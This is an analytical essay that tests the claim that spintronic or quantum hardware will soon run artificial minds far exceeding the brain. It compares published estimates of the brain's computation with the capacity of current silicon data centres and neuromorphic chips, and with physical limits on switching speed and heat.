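# Spintronic and quantum hardware as substrates for very large artificial minds

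## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Spintronic devices store or process information using the magnetic direction (the spin) of electrons as well as their charge. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Engineers want spintronics mainly for memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, and quantum computers mainly for chemistry and code-breaking. But some futurists think that within a few decades one of these technologies will run artificial minds with many times the computing capacity of a human brain.

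The claim appears in about its barest form in two short blog posts from August 2012 by the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. According to one, an "artificial mega mind" would exist "within the next few decades", and we would need only flush the toilet to power it. According to the other, people would soon have to face intellects far greater than their own, "whether via spintronics or some quantum breakthrough". Neither post contains an argument, only a sentence or a few and links to science news, so any support for the claim has to come from the linked research.

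The toilet is easy to explain, because one link led to an Oregon State University report on generating electricity from wastewater. Scientific American's *Oregon breakthrough in generating electricity from wastewater* covered the same work, which has no bearing on computing. The same post linked to an experiment on electron spins by IBM and ETH Zurich. The "quantum breakthrough" post had one link, to a ScienceDaily page with the date 19 August 2012 in its address. ScienceDaily published *Researchers make quantum processor capable of factoring a composite number* (2012) that day, about a small processor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. That story is probably the one linked, and it fits the post's wording, but the date alone isn't enough to confirm it.

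### De Garis, Bostrom and Kurzweil

The "mega mind" post opens with Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent the 1990s trying to evolve neural-network circuits on reconfigurable chips. He calls an artificial intellect vastly more capable than a human an "artilect". In his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build such machines, with "Cosmists" in favour and "Terrans" prepared to fight to stop them. He put their capacities at "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". The technologies he relied on included memory with one bit per atom, computing that erases no information and so need not overheat, molecular-scale manufacturing, and topological quantum computing, a proposed kind of quantum computing whose design protects it against noise. He wrote flatly that artilects would be topological quantum computers.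 Spintronics is not on his list, so the post's inclusion of it must come from another source.

De Garis also conceded that the best supercomputers of the day were "far from being intelligent by human standards", even though he estimated that they already came close to the brain's raw processing rate. He attributed this to a lack of neuroscientific knowledge about how the brain uses its circuits.

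Two better-known writers also looked to new hardware, though with less commitment to any one kind. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) based his case mostly on Moore's law, which he took to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months. He mentioned gallium arsenide, a faster semiconductor, and "quantum transistors" as ways to continue the trend past the limits of silicon. Quantum transistors are on-off switches that use a quantum effect but still handle ordinary bits, so his mention of them should not be read as early support for quantum computers. He discussed quantum computing itself in a note, as something we may have to consider in the longer term.

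In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter century and then far surpass it. His chapter on reaching the brain's capacity has sections on computing with spin and on quantum computing, but another section is titled "Nanotubes Are Still the Best Bet". So of the three, only de Garis tied his prediction to quantum computers, and none tied it to magnetic devices.

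### Spin, the spin helix and the tunnel junction

Every electron behaves like a tiny bar magnet because of a property called spin, although nothing literally turns. Measuring spin along any chosen axis gives one of only two results, up or down, so it can represent a bit. Silicon UK, covering the IBM work, gave the usual reasons for interest: devices that use spin should need less energy than devices that move charge, and very small groups of electrons could serve as storage.

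Aligned electron spins in a semiconductor soon point in different directions, because each spin rotates as its electron moves and every electron bounces along its own path. In 2003 theorists proposed a way to keep the spins ordered. If the material has the right internal forces, a spin's rotation angle depends only on how far its electron has travelled in one particular direction. All the electrons at the same spot then have the same spin direction, whatever route they took, and the spins form a regular striped pattern called the persistent spin helix.

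The IBM and ETH Zurich group saw that pattern directly. According to IBM's release, *Scientists "waltz" closer to using spintronics in computing* (2012), they used very short laser pulses to create thousands of aligned spins in a small spot of gallium arsenide and followed them with a scanning microscope. The spins travelled more than 10 micrometres. Their lifetime increased 30-fold to 1.1 nanoseconds, which implies that it was originally about 0.04 nanoseconds (1.1 ÷ 30). The sample was at 40 kelvin, or −233 °C.

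This was good physics, but it was far from a demonstration of hardware for a mind. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM Researchers Confirm Decade-Old Theory of Locking Electron Spin Rotation* pointed out that 1.1 nanoseconds, the time the information survives, is about one cycle of a 1 GHz processor. The researchers did not build a switch or a memory cell, let alone a circuit. Gian Salis of IBM described the result as a step towards spin-based transistors.

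Most serious proposals for magnetic computing use a different device, the magnetic tunnel junction, which has two magnetic layers separated by an insulator about a nanometre thick. An insulator would normally block current, but some electrons cross this one through a quantum effect called tunnelling. More electrons cross when the two layers are magnetised in the same direction, because the far layer then has more room for electrons of the matching spin. The junction's resistance is therefore lower when the layers are aligned than when they point in opposite directions. One layer's direction is fixed, and a control current can flip the other's to store a bit, which a circuit reads by measuring the resistance.

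A grid of such junctions makes a memory chip, called MRAM. The bit lasts because the very many spins in a magnet keep one another aligned. Makers of MRAM commonly specify that it retains data for ten years, or about 3 × 10^8 seconds, which is roughly 10^17 times longer than the spins in the helix kept their direction. The junction also works at room temperature. Tunnel junctions are therefore a better starting point for defending the 2012 claim than the experiment the post linked to.

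### Qubits and the factoring of 15

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two until someone measures it, which gives 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the combination. Several qubits can also share a joint state, so a full description of N qubits takes 2^N numbers, or 16 for four qubits and about a thousand for ten. De Garis took this to mean that a quantum computer computes 2^N things at a time, which is misleading because measuring N qubits yields only N bits. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers tend to cancel, so that the measurement is likely to give the right one. People know how to do this only for some problems.

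Factoring is the best-known success of quantum computing. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting a number into its prime factors by finding the period of a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, we can use the powers of 4, which are 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. Dividing them by 15 leaves remainders of 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on, which repeat with a period of two. From that period, school arithmetic gives the factors, 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5. A quantum computer would be useful for a number of 600 digits, because no known classical method finds the period in a reasonable time.

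The Santa Barbara group ran a version of this on a chip a quarter of an inch square. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Researchers Demonstrate That 15=3x5 About Half of the Time* describes the chip's nine quantum elements, four superconducting qubits and five microwave resonators. The researchers repeated the calculation 150,000 times, and Popular Science's *Quantum Processor Calculates That 15 = 3×5 (With Almost 50% Accuracy!)* (2012) gives the success rate as 48 percent. This is close to the 50 percent a perfect machine would achieve on this problem, because half of its runs would return a result from which no factor follows. Since anyone can check that 3 × 5 = 15, a failed run can be recognized and repeated.

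A more serious limitation is that the chip could not have factored an arbitrary number. Erik Lucero, the lead author, described the experiment in his doctoral thesis, *Computing prime factors using a Josephson phase-qubit architecture* (2012), as a "compiled version" of Shor's algorithm, meaning that the circuit was simplified for one particular number. The simplifications used at the time relied on knowing the answer.

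Lucero and his colleague Andrew Cleland acknowledged that much work remained. Cleland thought the same concepts would apply to larger numbers but would need a much bigger processor, which he expected to be hard to build. Lucero spoke of going from nine elements to hundreds, then thousands, then millions. He also expected a quantum computer to beat a classical one at factoring very large numbers by about 15 orders of magnitude. That figure applies to factoring, though a reader who sees it next to a prediction about giant minds could easily mistake it for a general gain in speed. The experiment did not involve learning or neural networks.

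### Artificial neurons and the energy they use

The artificial neuron, a simple calculation loosely modelled on a nerve cell, links such devices to a mind. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. With inputs of 1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −2 and 0.25, the total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75. A rule then turns the total into an output, for example "send 1 if the total exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0". Training a network of these neurons means adjusting the weights until the outputs are useful.

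A synaptic operation, named after the synapses that join nerve cells, is one multiplication by a weight and the addition that follows. These operations make up most of the computation. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs a million of them for one pass, but applies the output rule only 1,000 times. Real nerve cells exchange brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter, and the weighted sum omits this. How much the omission matters for intelligence has to be learned from studying brains rather than device physics.

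Tunnel junctions fit this picture naturally. The current through any resistor equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, which measures how easily current passes. If the voltage stands for the input and the conductance for the weight, the current is their product, and joining the wires from several junctions adds their currents. Qubits have no such direct match with a synapse. For a quantum computer to help, someone must find a part of the learning calculation that a quantum algorithm can shorten, as Shor's algorithm does for factoring.

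Whatever device a machine uses, the power it draws equals the number of operations it performs per second times the energy each one takes. A machine that performs 10^15 synaptic operations per second at one picojoule (10^-12 joules) each draws 10^15 × 10^-12 = 1,000 watts, about as much as an electric heater. At one femtojoule (10^-15 joules) each, it would draw one watt. Cutting the energy per operation a thousandfold therefore allows either the same machine to run on far less power or a machine a thousand times larger to run on the same power, which is why claims about new hardware so often depend on the energy per operation.

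A laboratory can also easily make this figure look better than it is by reporting only the energy that a single device uses and leaving out the control circuits, the movement of data across the chip and the cooling. The Register (2012) pointed out in its coverage of the spin helix that unless spintronic devices ran at or near room temperature, refrigeration would use far more power than the devices could save.

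That is slightly overstated. To move one joule of heat from 40 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, an ideal refrigerator needs (300 − 40) ÷ 40 = 6.5 joules of work. A refrigerator five times worse than ideal needs 32.5 joules. With that refrigerator, a cold device that used a hundredth of its rival's energy would still use less overall, but one that used a tenth would not. Cooling takes far more work for quantum processors like the one at Santa Barbara. *UCSB Physicists Demonstrate the Quantum von Neumann Architecture* notes that such circuits show quantum behaviour only at very low temperatures. Superconducting qubits typically run at around 0.02 kelvin, where even an ideal refrigerator needs about 15,000 joules of work for each joule of heat it removes. A quantum computer can make up for this only if it needs enormously fewer steps than its classical rival.

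### The steps in the claim

Using these ideas, we can split the sentence about spintronics and quantum breakthroughs into six claims, all of which have to be true.

1. A mind needs a known amount of computation. Without at least a rough figure, nobody can say that a machine has more capacity than a brain, or how much more.
2. Physics permits far more computation than that, in a machine of feasible size and with a feasible supply of power.
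3. The devices perform the right operations cheaply, with the wiring, the control circuits and the cooling on the bill. For a magnetic device this means synaptic operations. For a quantum computer it means a real saving on some calculation that a mind needs.
4. Engineers can build the devices in sufficient number and make them work together. De Garis counted 10^15 synapses in a human brain, so a machine with one device per synapse would need 10^15 devices. The Santa Barbara chip had nine quantum elements.
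5. Capacity yields ability. De Garis granted that raw processing power was not intelligence, and Bostrom wrote that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware.
6. All of this happens within decades. "The next few decades", counted from 2012, runs to the 2040s or thereabouts.

The published arguments cover these claims very unevenly. De Garis wrote mostly about what physics permits. The two experiments of 2012 concern only the earliest stage of device development. Bostrom spent much of his paper on how much computation a brain performs and where the software might come from, and his answers to both would apply equally well to a machine built from ordinary silicon chips. If machines far more capable than people arrive on silicon, the bloggers of 2012 will have correctly predicted the minds but not the hardware.

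A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than it seems when each step is plausible. A reader who gave each of the six steps an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole chain about 26 percent (0.8^6). The steps are not independent, since cheap devices attract the money that gets them built in large numbers, so the reader's figure should probably be somewhat higher. The "or" in the original sentence also raises the odds, because if quantum computers turn out to be useless for neural networks, magnetic devices may still work, and vice versa. The step from capacity to ability has no such alternative, so if it is wrong, both routes fail.

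## How much computation a mind needs and what silicon already supplies

De Garis estimated the brain's processing rate at 10^16 bits per second. He assumed 10^11 neurons, each connected to about 10^4 others, which gives 10^15 synapses. He also assumed that each synapse signals at most 10 times a second, and counted each signal as one bit.

Many published estimates of the computation a mind needs multiply the number of synapses by a signalling rate and by the number of operations per signal. Estimates of the synapse count mostly agree to within a factor of ten. Researchers disagree far more about how much computation it takes to replace a living cell, which is the main reason published figures range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second.

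### From synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts. He measures computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. A synaptic operation counts as two FLOPs because it consists of a multiplication and an addition.

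Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so de Garis's number is at the top of that range. But Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 signals per second is too high. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. The brain's energy supply is better evidence. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 pulses per second for each neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each synapse, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second for the brain.

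In the simplest case, processing a signal takes one FLOP. A nerve pulse either arrives or doesn't, so a computer can represent its effect by adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, with no multiplication. One research group found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. His upper figure is 100 FLOPs per signal, which covers the 40 that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed for the way a pulse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for whatever else matters. Carlsmith adds another 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal for learning, which doesn't change the order of magnitude.

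The result is a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. De Garis's 10^16 falls inside the range partly by luck, since his signalling rate is probably too high, while one bit per signal is about the least he could have allowed.

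### Why some estimates are so much higher

Estimates of the brain's computation vary partly because researchers model neuron firing in different ways. A simple model, in which the cell adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million per neuron and 10^17 in all. Several deep neural networks trained to imitate single neurons take 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, which would mean 10^18 to 10^21 for a whole brain.

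The amount of computation also depends on how the program handles time. A program that computes only when a signal arrives handles 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. One that updates every synapse every millisecond makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, most of which change nothing.

The highest figures are for whole brain emulation, which means copying the brain's mechanisms in software rather than only matching its abilities. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that this would take 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 if the emulation also had to track the brain's metabolism, and 10^43 if it had to reproduce the random behaviour of single molecules. The consensus in an informal poll at a workshop on emulation was somewhere between the first two. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain simulations, has estimated that a real-time molecular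 simulation would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is less than a ten-trillionth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for what sounds like a similar task, so neither estimate is reliable.

The brain's power supply is a reason to doubt that intelligence depends on detail at that level. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A simulation that needs 10^43 operations per second uses most of them to model the motion of molecules. Simulating an abacus atom by atom could take a similar number of operations, but we could infer very little from that number about how much arithmetic an abacus does. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he and several of his experts found reasoning of this kind persuasive.

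He also points out that a brain can show only how much computation is enough, just as counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving any of it out. Present methods are unlikely to settle this soon. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings engineers understand completely, and the results did not meaningfully describe how it processes information. Simple models seem the better starting point here because the question is about performing tasks,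 not copying a brain. Artificial networks already perform demanding tasks with neurons far simpler than the Hodgkin–Huxley kind.

### What the brain does with 20 watts

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, put the brain's total power use at 17 to 20 watts, of which the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3. Their breakdown of those 3 watts comes from an energy audit by Levy and Calvert. Communication between cells takes about 1.67 watts, computation only about 0.05 watts, and modifying synapses the remaining 1.3 watts or so. Lennie's older budget divides the neocortex's energy by mechanism instead, with 28 percent used just to keep neurons at their resting voltage.

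Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10^14 signals per second gives 0.2 picojoules for each signal that arrives at a synapse. The result ranges from 2 picojoules at 10^13 signals per second to 0.02 picojoules at 10^15. Here we attribute all of the brain's power to its synapses, including the power used for basic upkeep. If we count only the 0.05 watts used for computation, the middle figure falls by a factor of 400, to 0.5 femtojoules.

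Half a femtojoule is the fairer brain figure to compare with a magnetic device measured on its own, and 0.2 picojoules, the figure for the whole brain, is fairer for a complete machine. Comparing a lone device with the whole brain makes the device look several hundred times better than it is.

### What one data centre supplies

The largest known AI data centre by computing capacity is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to SpaceXAI. *Colossus 2*, a page the research group Epoch AI updated in August 2026, estimates its power and computing capacity from satellite images, company filings and the visible cooling equipment. The computing hardware could draw 946 megawatts, more than San Diego's average of about 800. At its peak it could perform 2.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, or 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent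 as the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI.

Dividing the site's power by its speed gives 946 × 10^6 ÷ (2.20 × 10^21) = 4.3 × 10^-13 joules, or 0.43 picojoules, per operation. Chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, but a synaptic operation combines both, so the site performs 1.1 × 10^21 synaptic operations per second at 0.86 picojoules each.

The next table divides the site's 2.20 × 10^21 operations by various estimates for the brain. The last column multiplies each estimate by 0.43 picojoules to get the power that one brain's worth of computation would draw.

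| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | Brains in Colossus 2 | Power per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 220 million | 4.3 watts |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^15 | 2.2 million | 430 watts |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 22,000 | 43 kilowatts |
| Emulation, pulsing neurons | 10^18 | 2,200 | 430 kilowatts |
| Carlsmith, under 10 percent likely to need more | 10^21 | 2.2 | 430 megawatts |
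| Emulation with metabolism | 10^25 | 0.0002 | 4.3 terawatts |

By every figure in Carlsmith's range, a machine built from ordinary silicon already has many thousands of times the raw speed of a human brain. By de Garis's count of 10^16 signals per second, with one synaptic operation per signal, the site amounts to 110,000 brains. That is far below the 10^40 bits per second he expected from a hand-held artilect. But the more modest claim that machines will have far more computing capacity than a brain within decades can come true on silicon, without spintronics or qubits, unless a mind needs something close to the metabolic level of detail.

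The data centre estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The 946 megawatts exclude cooling, which together with other overheads adds 20 to 40 percent under the same source's default assumptions. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed, and Epoch AI puts average power use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Its newer count lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would raise every entry in the third column by about a third. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the brain estimate, which is a factor of 10,000. Growth matters more, since Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

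Silicon uses 0.86 picojoules per synaptic operation, only about four times the brain's middle figure of 0.2 per signal. The brain's larger advantage is that most of its synapses are idle at any moment. For 10^14 synapses that each receive one signal per second, a chip that did one synaptic operation per signal would need 86 watts, while a chip that updated every synapse every millisecond would need 86 kilowatts. A brain signal may also be equivalent to many operations, which would widen the gap further. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, matching the brain's computation on silicon takes about 20 times the brain's power.

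### Memory is a tighter limit than speed

A mind also has to store its weights. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Katti and colleagues list the H100's memory as 80 gigabytes, so one brain's weights would fill 1,250 to 12,500 of these chips, although by Carlsmith's middle estimate a single H100 computes as fast as two brains. The memory of 1.112 million H100s would total about 9 × 10^16 bytes, enough for the weights of 90 to 900 brains. Colossus 2 actually has fewer, newer chips with more memory each, which come to a similar total.

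The right count depends on what the machine is for. Two million copies of one mind could share a single set of weights, much as AI companies already serve many users at once from one copy of a model. For two million different minds, or one very large one, memory would run out before computing power. A "mega mind" in today's largest data centre could have hundreds, rather than millions, of times as many weights as a brain has synapses.

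Eugene Izhikevich's simulation on the scale of a human brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. In 2009, an IBM group led by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan estimated that a human-scale simulation in real time would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s, even though their program updated synapses only when a pulse arrived.

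Moving the weights is also a problem. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, while its arithmetic units can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. To keep those units busy, the chip must use each byte it reads for about 590 operations, for instance by applying the same weight to many users' requests. If it used each weight only once per read, as a copy of a brain might have to, it would run at about 0.3 percent of its peak speed. A brain stores each weight at the synapse that uses it, so only the pulses have to move.

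Katti and colleagues base much of their case for new hardware on what they call the "memory wall", the growing gap between the size of AI models and the memory of a chip. They also argue that ordinary chips are approaching a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. Energy per operation has fallen by more than twelve orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and if they are right about the floor, Colossus 2 is only about four times above it. The floor is probably the strongest general argument for magnetic devices and their rivals, but it can't be very rigid, because the same article lists a silicon chip already below it.

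### Silicon chips modelled on nerve cells

That chip is Intel's Loihi 2, which Katti and colleagues credit with 15 trillion operations per joule, or 0.067 picojoules each. It is neuromorphic, meaning that its design borrows from the brain. Neuromorphic chips keep weights close to the circuits that use them and communicate mostly by pulses, so they do little work when there is little activity. The article gives 6.4 trillion operations per joule for SpiNNaker2, a similar chip from the German company SpiNNcloud, and 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100. The H100 figure assumes a peak rate that the chip reaches only by skipping weights that are zero. Epoch AI uses half that rate, which gives the H100 about 2.8 trillion operations per joule and makes Loihi 2 about five times as efficient.

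Neuromorphic chips still have far fewer neurons and synapses than a human brain. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and draws 65 milliwatts. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, which would draw 25 kilowatts, not counting the links between them. The largest machines come closer to the brain's scale. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) list 1.15 billion neurons for Hala Point, Intel's Loihi 2 system, and 5.2 billion for a SpiNNaker2 system, or 1.3 and 6 percent of the brain's 86 billion. They expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026.

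Neuron counts exaggerate how close these machines are to minds. Kudithipudi and colleagues acknowledge a substantial gap between laboratory demonstrations and real tasks at scale. According to Katti and colleagues, networks that communicate by pulses remain hard to train, and most neuromorphic chips run networks that were trained on ordinary hardware. They see the best near-term uses in sensors and small robots, and think it unlikely that such chips will soon be used alongside Nvidia's in data centres. Intel and SpiNNcloud have therefore shown that brain-like hardware can save energy, but not yet that it helps to build a more capable system, a problem that makers of magnetic devices will also face.

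### From capacity to ability

The sceptic's best example is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Biologists have had a map of them since 1986, and any laptop has far more speed than it needs to run a network of that size. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers did not know the strength of the connections or the rules by which the cells respond and change.

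De Garis expected neuroscience to fill that gap, but AI companies have mostly let a computer find the weights by training. This gives supporters of the claim their best argument, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Training also takes far more computation than running the finished network. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the leading AI supercomputers have kept pace. Some of Carlsmith's 2020 examples of what a brain can do, such as writing software from a description and solving competition mathematics, have since come within reach of systems trained this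 way on silicon.

Still, training computation can't be the whole explanation. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's middle estimate a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOPs while growing up and learning a profession. At peak speed, Colossus 2 could do that many in under eight minutes, or in about 13 hours at his high estimate. If operations were all that mattered, 13 hours on this machine would be enough to produce the equivalent of an educated adult. But a person starts with whatever evolution built in, learns through a body in the world, and may use a better learning method than anyone has programmed. Better algorithms and data can therefore substitute for a great deal of hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips.

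So capacity yields ability only when the training method and data can make use of it. New hardware therefore faces a harder test than speed or energy use alone. A device that only ran finished networks would lower the cost of using a mind, but training, the expensive step, would still happen on ordinary chips. To do more, a magnetic or quantum machine would have to take over part of the training or make possible networks too large for ordinary memory.

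### The yardstick

The table below gives four quantities that any proposed hardware for a mind must supply. The Colossus 2 column uses the August 2026 figures, with the H100's memory and peak speeds throughout. The brain's energy figures come from the calculation above.

| Quantity | Human brain | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 9 × 10^16, at one byte each |
| Synaptic operations per second | 10^13 to 10^15 signals, each worth 1 to 100 FLOPs | 1.1 × 10^21 |
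| Joules per operation | 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-12 per signal for the whole brain; about 5 × 10^-16 for computation alone | 8.6 × 10^-13, or up to 1.2 × 10^-12 with cooling |
| Data moved per second | 10^10 to 10^11 pulses, each branching to 1,000 to 10,000 synapses; the weights stay where they are | up to 3.7 × 10^18 bytes between memory and processors |

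## The atom-scale machine and the physical limits on it

De Garis's "trillions of trillions" calculation assumes that every atom stores one bit and switches between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). A hand-held object would then store a trillion trillion (10^24) bits and process "roughly" 10^40 bits per second. An artilect the size of an asteroid would process 10^52 bits per second. Compared with his figure of 10^16 for a human brain, the hand-held machine's rate is 10^24 times higher and the asteroid's is 10^36 times higher.

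The first product is too high by a factor of ten, because 10^24 bits × 10^15 switches per second is 10^39. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) gets 10^40 for a heavier object, using the same switching rate and the roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter. The asteroid figure is about right on de Garis's own assumptions. Reaching 10^52 switches per second at 10^15 per atom takes 10^37 atoms, which by Lloyd's count weigh 10^12 kilograms, as much as a rock a little under a kilometre across. The assumptions deserve more attention than the factor-of-ten error, which hardly matters in a claim this large.

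### One bit per atom

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, saw no physical reason an atom could not store a bit. In 2000, quantum computers already stored information on individual atoms and nuclei, though on fewer than ten of them. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology built a larger memory at nearly this scale, storing about a kilobyte in the positions of missing chlorine atoms on a copper surface at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). In 2017 an IBM team wrote and read a bit in the magnetism of a single holmium atom at a few degrees above absolute zero.

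The holmium experiment comes closest to de Garis's first assumption, and it stored data magnetically. But the atoms supporting the holmium stored no data. The cold also matters, because a single atom lacks the many aligned spins that keep an MRAM bit stable at room temperature. Lloyd made the same point about computers in general, which use billions of electrons per bit partly because this makes them reliable and easier to manufacture.

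Both teams used a scanning tunnelling microscope, in which a fine needle hovers just above a surface and reads or changes one atom at a time. The needle can't reach atoms inside a solid, so the 10^24 atoms would have to lie on a surface. In a single layer, spaced 0.25 nanometres apart, they would cover about 60,000 square metres, or nine football pitches.

Even with a better method of access, getting data in and out would be slow. Reading 10^24 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second, the rate in Lloyd's example, would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years. Using all the memory bandwidth estimated for Colossus 2 would cut this to about nine hours. Slow transfer is a problem only for minds on de Garis's scale, since one brain's weights, at most 8 × 10^15 bits, would load in a little over two hours at Lloyd's rate.

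### Switching in a femtosecond

A system's energy limits how fast it can change. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, takes at least h/4E to reach a state that a measurement can distinguish with certainty from the original. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

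The simplest case is an atom in an equal combination of two states, one with energy 0 and one with energy 2E, so its average energy is E. Each state's phase turns like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to the state's energy. The hand for energy 0 stands still, while the other completes a turn in a time of h/2E. After half a turn, at h/4E, it points the opposite way, so the sum of the two states has become their difference. A measurement can perfectly distinguish the sum from the difference, so the bit has flipped.

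The general proof works for any combination of energies E_n with probabilities p_n that add up to 1. A measurement can tell the state at time t from the starting state only if their overlap is zero. This requires the sum of p_n × cos(x_n) and the sum of p_n × sin(x_n) to both be zero, where x_n = 2πE_n t/h. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging this inequality over the energies and setting both sums to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy, so t must be at least h/(4E).

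The newer proof rules out very fast switching at a low average energy, which an older bound by Mandelstam and Tamm allowed because it used the spread of energies instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) showed in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that the two bounds together are tight, so no other proof can raise the minimum switching time.

For a femtosecond switch, E is at least 6.6 × 10^-34 ÷ (4 × 10^-15) = 1.66 × 10^-19 joules, or 1.03 electronvolts. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long sequence of different states, as a computer does, needs twice as much. De Garis's 10^24 atoms would therefore hold between 166 and 331 kilojoules. If they are silicon atoms, they weigh 47 grams, so the machine would hold roughly the energy released by one to two times its weight in TNT.

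The bound requires the machine to hold this energy, but not to lose any of it. An electronvolt or two per atom is also ordinary in chemistry, and Lloyd gives 10^15 operations per second as the natural limit for the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. De Garis's femtosecond is therefore physically reasonable. But the machine would have to control the energy very well, because 1.03 electronvolts per atom would heat a typical solid by about 4,000 degrees if it leaked into the vibration of the atoms.

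### The heat from erasing bits

Erasing a bit takes energy. As a machine moves from one state to the next, physics never merges two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must go either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, as 2.85 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

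A hand-held machine that erased 10^40 bits per second would release 10^40 × 2.85 × 10^-21 = 2.85 × 10^19 watts, more than 160 times the sunlight the Earth intercepts (about 1.74 × 10^17 watts). With the corrected figure of 10^39, it would still release 16 times as much as the Earth intercepts, and the asteroid would give off as much heat as 75,000 Suns. De Garis wrote that atomic-scale circuits would explode from the heat unless they computed reversibly.

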